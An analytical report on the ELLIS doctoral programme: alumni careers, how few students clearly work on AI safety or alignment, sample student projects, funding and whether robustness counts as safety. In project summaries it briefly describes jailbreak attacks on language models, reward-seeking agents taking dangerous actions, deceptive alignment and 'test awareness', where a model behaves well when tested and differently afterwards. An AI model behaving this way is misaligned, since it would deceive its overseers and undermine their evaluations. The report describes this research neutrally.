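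Alumni careers are a little more informative, because anyone can check where someone works. Giambattista Parascandolo, one of the first ELLIS students, leads research on reasoning at OpenAI. Zhijing Jin is at the University of Toronto and also has a post at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen. Gresele is in Copenhagen, and Karsten Roth is at Google DeepMind in Zurich. Of these four successful researchers, two work for American-owned companies and one is mainly in Canada. Their careers show that the programme has had very able students, but ELLIS had obvious reasons to feature people like these, so we can't infer from them how many graduates stayed in Europe.

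ELLIS does not appear to have published a breakdown of where all its graduates went. It keeps a *PhD & Postdoc Alumni List*, but even a complete list of names would not show this without job titles and countries. The winners of its dissertation award do not show it either, because ELLIS accepts any European dissertation in AI, including those written outside the programme.

Joint papers would be a more direct test of joint supervision, because a student who publishes with both advisors has probably gained something from the second. Anyone could count these papers from public records, but there appears to be no such count for the programme, no independent evaluation of its training, and no comparison of its students with similar students outside it.

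Even excellent results would be hard to interpret without a comparison, because ELLIS selects people with outstanding records and places them with leading researchers. Most of them would probably do well without an exchange or a symposium.

ELLIS may already have the records for a fair test. About half of the candidates with an offer in the 2021/22 round joined, and many from both groups should be finishing their doctorates about now. Since all of them had impressed an advisor enough to get an offer, ELLIS could compare where those who joined and those who did not now work, and how often they publish with research groups in other countries. The comparison would be imperfect because some people turned ELLIS down for a university they thought better. ELLIS could also compare its students with others in the same lab who have the same primary advisor but no co-advisor abroad. That would come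 closer to isolating what the exchange adds, although advisors may put their strongest students forward for ELLIS.

For now, applicants can make a small version of the second comparison before accepting an offer by asking the advisor's current students, in and outside ELLIS, whether the exchange led to a paper, a lasting collaboration or a job.

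## How many students work on robustness, safety and alignment

Nobody appears to have published a count of ELLIS students who work on AI safety. The closest official figure covers a broader subject and only the 2025/26 intake. ELLIS reports that 22 per cent of the 121 students admitted in that round, or about 27 people, named "Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning" as a research interest. Robustness is a model's ability to keep working correctly when its inputs are noisy, differ from the training data or come from an attacker. "Trustworthy" is a looser term that can also cover privacy, fairness and explanation.

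### Limits of the 22 per cent figure

Students could name several areas. The nine shares in ELLIS's announcement add up to 171 per cent, led by deep learning at 55 and computer vision at 30, so the average student named at least 1.7 areas. Robustness may have been only a minor interest for some of the 27.

The percentages also measure students' interests rather than their thesis topics. They probably come from the application form, which students fill in months before they know which advisor will hire them. A student who chose both computer vision and robustness may end up writing a thesis on reconstructing three-dimensional scenes.

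Some of the 27 may never start. ELLIS selected 90 people in the 2024/25 round, but only 74 of them joined in 2025, according to its annual report. At the same rate, about 22 of the 27 would join.

The 22 per cent figure covers only the 2025/26 intake, about a quarter of the programme's roughly 500 students. It also excludes students who joined by nomination, a route that accounts for a little under 30 per cent of admissions, so it should not be applied to the whole programme. ELLIS gave no topic shares when it announced the 2023/24 and 2024/25 intakes, so a trend cannot be established.

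The 2026 call has separate areas for safety, for privacy, and for interpretability and fairness, and another that combines security with program synthesis and verification. ELLIS's written summary of the 2025/26 intake gives no figures for any of these. Each area's share is probably no higher than 22 per cent, since the summary seems to name the most popular areas first. Anyone who needs exact numbers could start with the chart of interests that ELLIS published with the summary, or ask the programme's office.

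Even a figure for "safety" might include other research. When ELLIS charted the fields of people nominated as Fellows and Scholars in 2025, it used one combined category, "Safety, Security, Synthesis & Verification". Much of that is ordinary computer science, such as proving that a program meets its specification. The call lists "Safety" separately, though that may be a punctuation error, and does not list alignment.

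The list has also changed over time. The 2021 version, which Johannes Kepler University Linz reproduced in its *Call for applications for the second ELLIS PhD program*, included robust and trustworthy machine learning but had no entry for safety, security or privacy. A safety researcher applying that year would probably have chosen robust and trustworthy machine learning.

### A better count from the student pages

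ELLIS has a public directory, the *PhD Students & Postdocs List*, and individual pages that usually give the person's project, track and dates. A count based on these pages would be much better than one based on the survey of interests. It would require picking a date, keeping only people whose doctorate or postdoc includes that date, and reading every project description.

Counting these students by searching titles for keywords would not work. Joachim Collin's project at KU Leuven has "alignment" in its title, but there the word means matching images with text. A search could also miss relevant work, such as Zhijing Jin's doctoral research, which ELLIS (2025) credits with advancing AI safety although the dissertation is called "Causality for Natural Language Processing".

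Under the rule in the table, each project goes in one category according to its main aim, and any other aim is recorded separately. If a project has two equal aims, it is classified by the one listed first in its description.

| Category | Main aim of the project | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Keep a model working correctly when data are noisy, shifted or chosen by an attacker | Nikola Konstantinov, Tobias Lorenz, Yavuz Durmazkeser, Oishi Deb |
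| Wider trustworthiness | Make a model explainable, fair, private or dependable in some other way | Giorgio Racca, Siddhartha Gairola, Jonas Klesen, Elias Kempf, Erik Derner |
| Safety other than alignment | Prevent harm from AI systems | Alexander Panfilov, Nils Kiele |
| Alignment | Make AI systems pursue what people intend | Guanhua Zhang |

Alignment is part of safety, so the total for safety is the sum of the last two rows. These 12 people are examples rather than a sample, so the group sizes don't show how common each topic is in the programme as a whole.

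#### Robustness

Konstantinov's project, described in ELLIS's *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, dealt with training data from many sources, some unreliable. It aimed to design algorithms with a mathematical guarantee that bad data could do only limited damage. The doctorate began in September 2017, three years before the ELLIS programme, so ELLIS can't take credit for the choice of topic.

Lorenz worked on guarantees for a model already in use. A neural network can misclassify a photograph after changes too small for a person to see. A certification method takes one input and a range of permitted changes, then calculates limits on the network's output across that range. If those limits show that the correct answer always scores highest, no permitted change can cause a misclassification. Some methods give a statistical guarantee instead of a certain one. According to ELLIS's page on Lorenz,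 typical results covered only simple, artificial changes, and the project aimed to extend them to more realistic ones.

Durmazkeser, at Delft University of Technology, seeks similar guarantees by combining learned models with rules and stored knowledge. In principle, a rule that stop signs have eight sides could help a vision system reject a wrong reading.

Deb, an industry-track student at Oxford, is the hardest of the four to classify. ELLIS's page describes Deb's research on autonomous systems for "safety-critical applications", where a failure could injure someone. The research concerns vulnerabilities, countermeasures and uncertainty, while safety is relevant because of where the systems would be used. Under the rule, the research counts as robustness, with safety as a second aim.

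#### Wider trustworthiness

Racca, at the University of Copenhagen, studies the theory of how language models generate text, including the tension between hallucination (false statements) and mode collapse (too narrow a range of outputs). The project emphasises privacy guarantees. Racca's ELLIS page mentions alignment only as an applied topic to explore during the exchange, so counting this as an alignment project would be too generous.

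Gairola's project aims to make vision models easier to interpret and more robust. It is classified here as interpretability work because interpretability comes first in both the title and the description. Klesen's thesis project was only about interpretability, including researchers' disagreement over how to define and measure it.

Kempf, in Freiburg, studies how neural networks represent and process sequences. ELLIS's page on Kempf lists AI safety as one goal, alongside better model designs. Because the research is about understanding networks, this report records safety as a second aim. Another reader could reasonably put Kempf under safety, so a careful count would need two people to sort the projects independently and report how often they disagreed.

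As a postdoc in Alicante, Derner examined bias, privacy and the social effects of language models, with a case study on Valencian. The project is about preventing harm in a broad sense, and someone who counts discrimination as a safety problem would move it down a row.

#### Safety and alignment

Panfilov, at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, studies attacks that get language models to ignore their safety training. According to ELLIS's page on Panfilov, the research question is whether the brittleness of neural networks makes it impossible to align them reliably, or whether the danger is smaller than it seems because attacks take a lot of computing power for what they achieve. The aim is to compare existing attacks fairly and work out how much harm they could do, so that developers can build better defences.

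Kiele works on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Such a system may find a rewarding action that is also dangerous. In a project at the University of Calgary, Kiele explores whether reasoning about consequences and constraints can reduce unsafe behaviour and make decisions easier to understand.

Of the 12 projects, Zhang's, at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, is the most clearly about alignment. Zhang's ELLIS page describes a mismatch between language models and human society and proposes more efficient ways for models to learn people's preferences from feedback. It also covers ways for ordinary users to correct a model collectively.

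By December 2026, six of the 12 had passed their planned end dates, including Zhang, whose date was 1 August. Some may have needed longer, but a count that ignored the dates would include Konstantinov, whose doctorate ended in 2022.

The project descriptions can also go out of date, because students usually write them early in the programme. Panfilov's description covers evaluating attacks, but ELLIS's annual report lists Panfilov as a co-author of a 2025 paper on separating instructions from data inside a language model, which is closer to building a defence. For students in their third or fourth year, recent papers would be a better guide than the project page.

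### The programme, the institute and the award

Confusing the ELLIS PhD programme with the ELLIS Institute Tübingen or the ELLIS PhD Award would inflate the count. The institute is a research centre that hires its own scientists and doctoral students, and the award is also open to people outside the programme.

Panfilov belongs to both the programme and the institute, but Luca Morlok may belong only to the institute. Morlok is a PhD student there who works on alignment with Rediet Abebe as advisor. Morlok (2025) lists the doctoral programme as the International Max Planck Research School for Intelligent Systems, which is a separate graduate school. Morlok could also belong to ELLIS, since students can belong to more than one school, as Karsten Roth did, but this listing is not enough to count Morlok as an ELLIS student.

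Maksym Andriushchenko was probably never an ELLIS PhD student, but is the easiest person to miscount as one. Andriushchenko won one of the two main ELLIS PhD Awards in 2025 and leads the AI Safety and Alignment group at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen. The winning thesis, on robustness and how neural networks generalise from training data, came from EPFL in Lausanne in 2024. ELLIS's award announcement mentions the programme in its entry on Jin but not in its entry on Andriushchenko, which names one advisor, Nicolas Flammarion of EPFL. The annual report makes the same distinction.

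ELLIS Institute Tübingen's page *AI Safety and Alignment* lists four doctoral students in Andriushchenko's group but not their graduate schools, so each would need to be checked against the programme's directory.

The ELLIS jobs board can also cause confusion. In April 2026 it advertised two doctoral posts at the Centre for Credible AI, *Young researchers (doctoral students) in theory, alignment, agents etc*, with alignment among the possible topics. A student hired that way would not automatically join the programme.

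### Who decides what students work on

ELLIS does not set quotas for research topics. Advisors do the hiring, so the mix of topics depends on who is recruiting and what their funding covers. ELLIS told shortlisted candidates in 2023 that the type of funding affects whether a thesis topic is open or already well defined. A candidate who wants to work on alignment should ask about funding at the interview, because an advisor who is interested in the subject may have a grant for a different one, such as medical imaging.

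In autumn 2025, a language processing group at the University of Copenhagen had a fellowship specifically on trustworthy language models, including interpretability and safety mechanisms, which the university advertised with its own application. For other posts starting in autumn 2026, the group welcomed any topic within its focus areas and asked candidates to apply through ELLIS.

Robustness is more established than alignment within ELLIS. One of the network's 16 research programmes, founded in 2019, is on robust machine learning, with applications such as health and autonomous vehicles. None has safety or alignment in its name. The programmes bring together senior researchers in a field for workshops and joint projects. They do not hire students, but they help determine which researchers become Fellows and Scholars, and so who can recruit students later. ELLIS began reviewing the programmes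 in September 2025.

#### ELSA's influence

The ELSA network shows how dedicated funding can support a topic. In an interview with Theobald (2024), *You meet top researchers and build up a network*, Lorenz described ELSA as focused on security and robustness, whereas ELLIS covers machine learning as a whole. According to Lorenz, ELSA paid for the doctoral post at the CISPA security research centre in Germany and part of the travel costs for the exchange at Oxford. Lorenz's main supervisor, Mario Fritz, also coordinated ELSA.

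Lorenz joined ELLIS in 2021, before ELSA's grant began in 2022, so ELSA supported robustness research already under way rather than leading Lorenz to the subject. It may have had more influence on students who started later.

The programme may have lost ELSA, the funder most closely tied to research on robustness, safety and alignment. ELSA's grant was due to run until 2025, and the 2026 ELLIS call does not list it as a funder. The call names ELIAS, ELLIOT and G-Research, none of which is mainly about safety. Advisors may have replaced the money from other sources.

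#### New safety groups

The groups of Andriushchenko, Jonas Geiping and Sahar Abdelnabi at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen probably do the most to promote work on alignment. Geiping's group works on safety and security, among other subjects, and he lists the ELLIS PhD programme as one of three routes for hiring students. Abdelnabi's group, COMPASS, started in October 2025, according to the Tübingen AI Center's *New Principal Investigators join the ELLIS Institute Tübingen*.

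Applicants need to check how each group is hiring. In May, ELLIS (2026) advertised three or four doctoral posts with Sahar Abdelnabi, with applications through the group's own form. But the form, *Work with Sahar Abdelnabi*, has an undated note in which Abdelnabi expects to take only one or two students, mainly through graduate schools. Candidates need a master's degree and some familiarity with safety research, but they don't need a publication.

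These groups have received funding specifically for safety. In February 2026 the institute announced that the British government had awarded the three group leaders a two-year grant (*ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety*). It pays for five researchers to work full time on test awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, which could let it behave well in tests and differently afterwards. The institute does not say whether the five are doctoral students. ELLIS requires three years of funding for a doctorate, so the grant alone could not support a new ELLIS student to the end. Andriushchenko also has a place in the Science of Trustworthy AI programme run by Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation.

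Even so, the effect on the whole programme would be modest. If each of the three groups took two students a year through the central call, those students would make up six of about 120, or 5 per cent. That could still be a large increase in the number of students working on alignment if there are currently as few as the scarcity of clear examples suggests.

The exchange could also bring more students into the field. Racca plans to explore alignment while abroad, and Abdelnabi's group offers funded visits of three to six months to PhD students from elsewhere. A six-month visit might count as the ELLIS exchange if Abdelnabi agreed to be the co-advisor and met the programme's conditions. A student whose main advisor does not work on safety could then work on it without changing university.

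### Does robustness count as AI safety?

Among the 12 examples, three projects are mainly about safety or alignment. Including robustness raises the total to seven, so any estimate for the whole programme will depend heavily on whether robustness is counted.

The argument for including robustness is that safeguards are of little use if they fail under pressure. In a 2025 talk, *AI Safety and Alignment Group*, Andriushchenko showed how a tiny change to a picture of a cat can make a model 99 per cent sure that it shows a vending machine, and pointed out that the safety guardrails of language models are brittle in a similar way. Panfilov's project starts from the same link. On this view, someone who learns to find and fix such weaknesses in image classifiers is learning a skill that safety research needs. Flammarion also paired the two, describing Andriushchenko's work as being on "safety and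 adversarial robustness" when EPFL (2025) reported the award.

The argument against is that robustness does not improve a system's goals. A model can resist every attack and still pursue something its users never wanted. Abdelnabi's research agenda includes deceptive alignment, in which a system only appears to share its developers' aims, and the gradual loss of human control over AI agents. A guarantee that small changes to an image will not alter a classifier's answer does little to address either problem. Much robustness research also has ordinary commercial uses, such as reading damaged road signs, and would go ahead without any concern about AI safety.

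Test awareness falls between the two positions. One could call it a robustness problem, because the model's behaviour changes with its surroundings. But the usual robustness methods assume that someone can specify in advance which changes to guard against, which is hard when the model may be looking for signs of a test.

The case for separate counts is stronger, because the label "robustness" does not show whether a project addresses a serious harm. Andriushchenko drew a similar distinction in a talk, describing the PhD as work on robustness and generalisation and the following two years as work on the safety of language models. A funder who wants to know how many students are trying to prevent harm from AI should use the narrow count. The broader count is more useful for estimating how many could later move into safety research, as Andriushchenko did.
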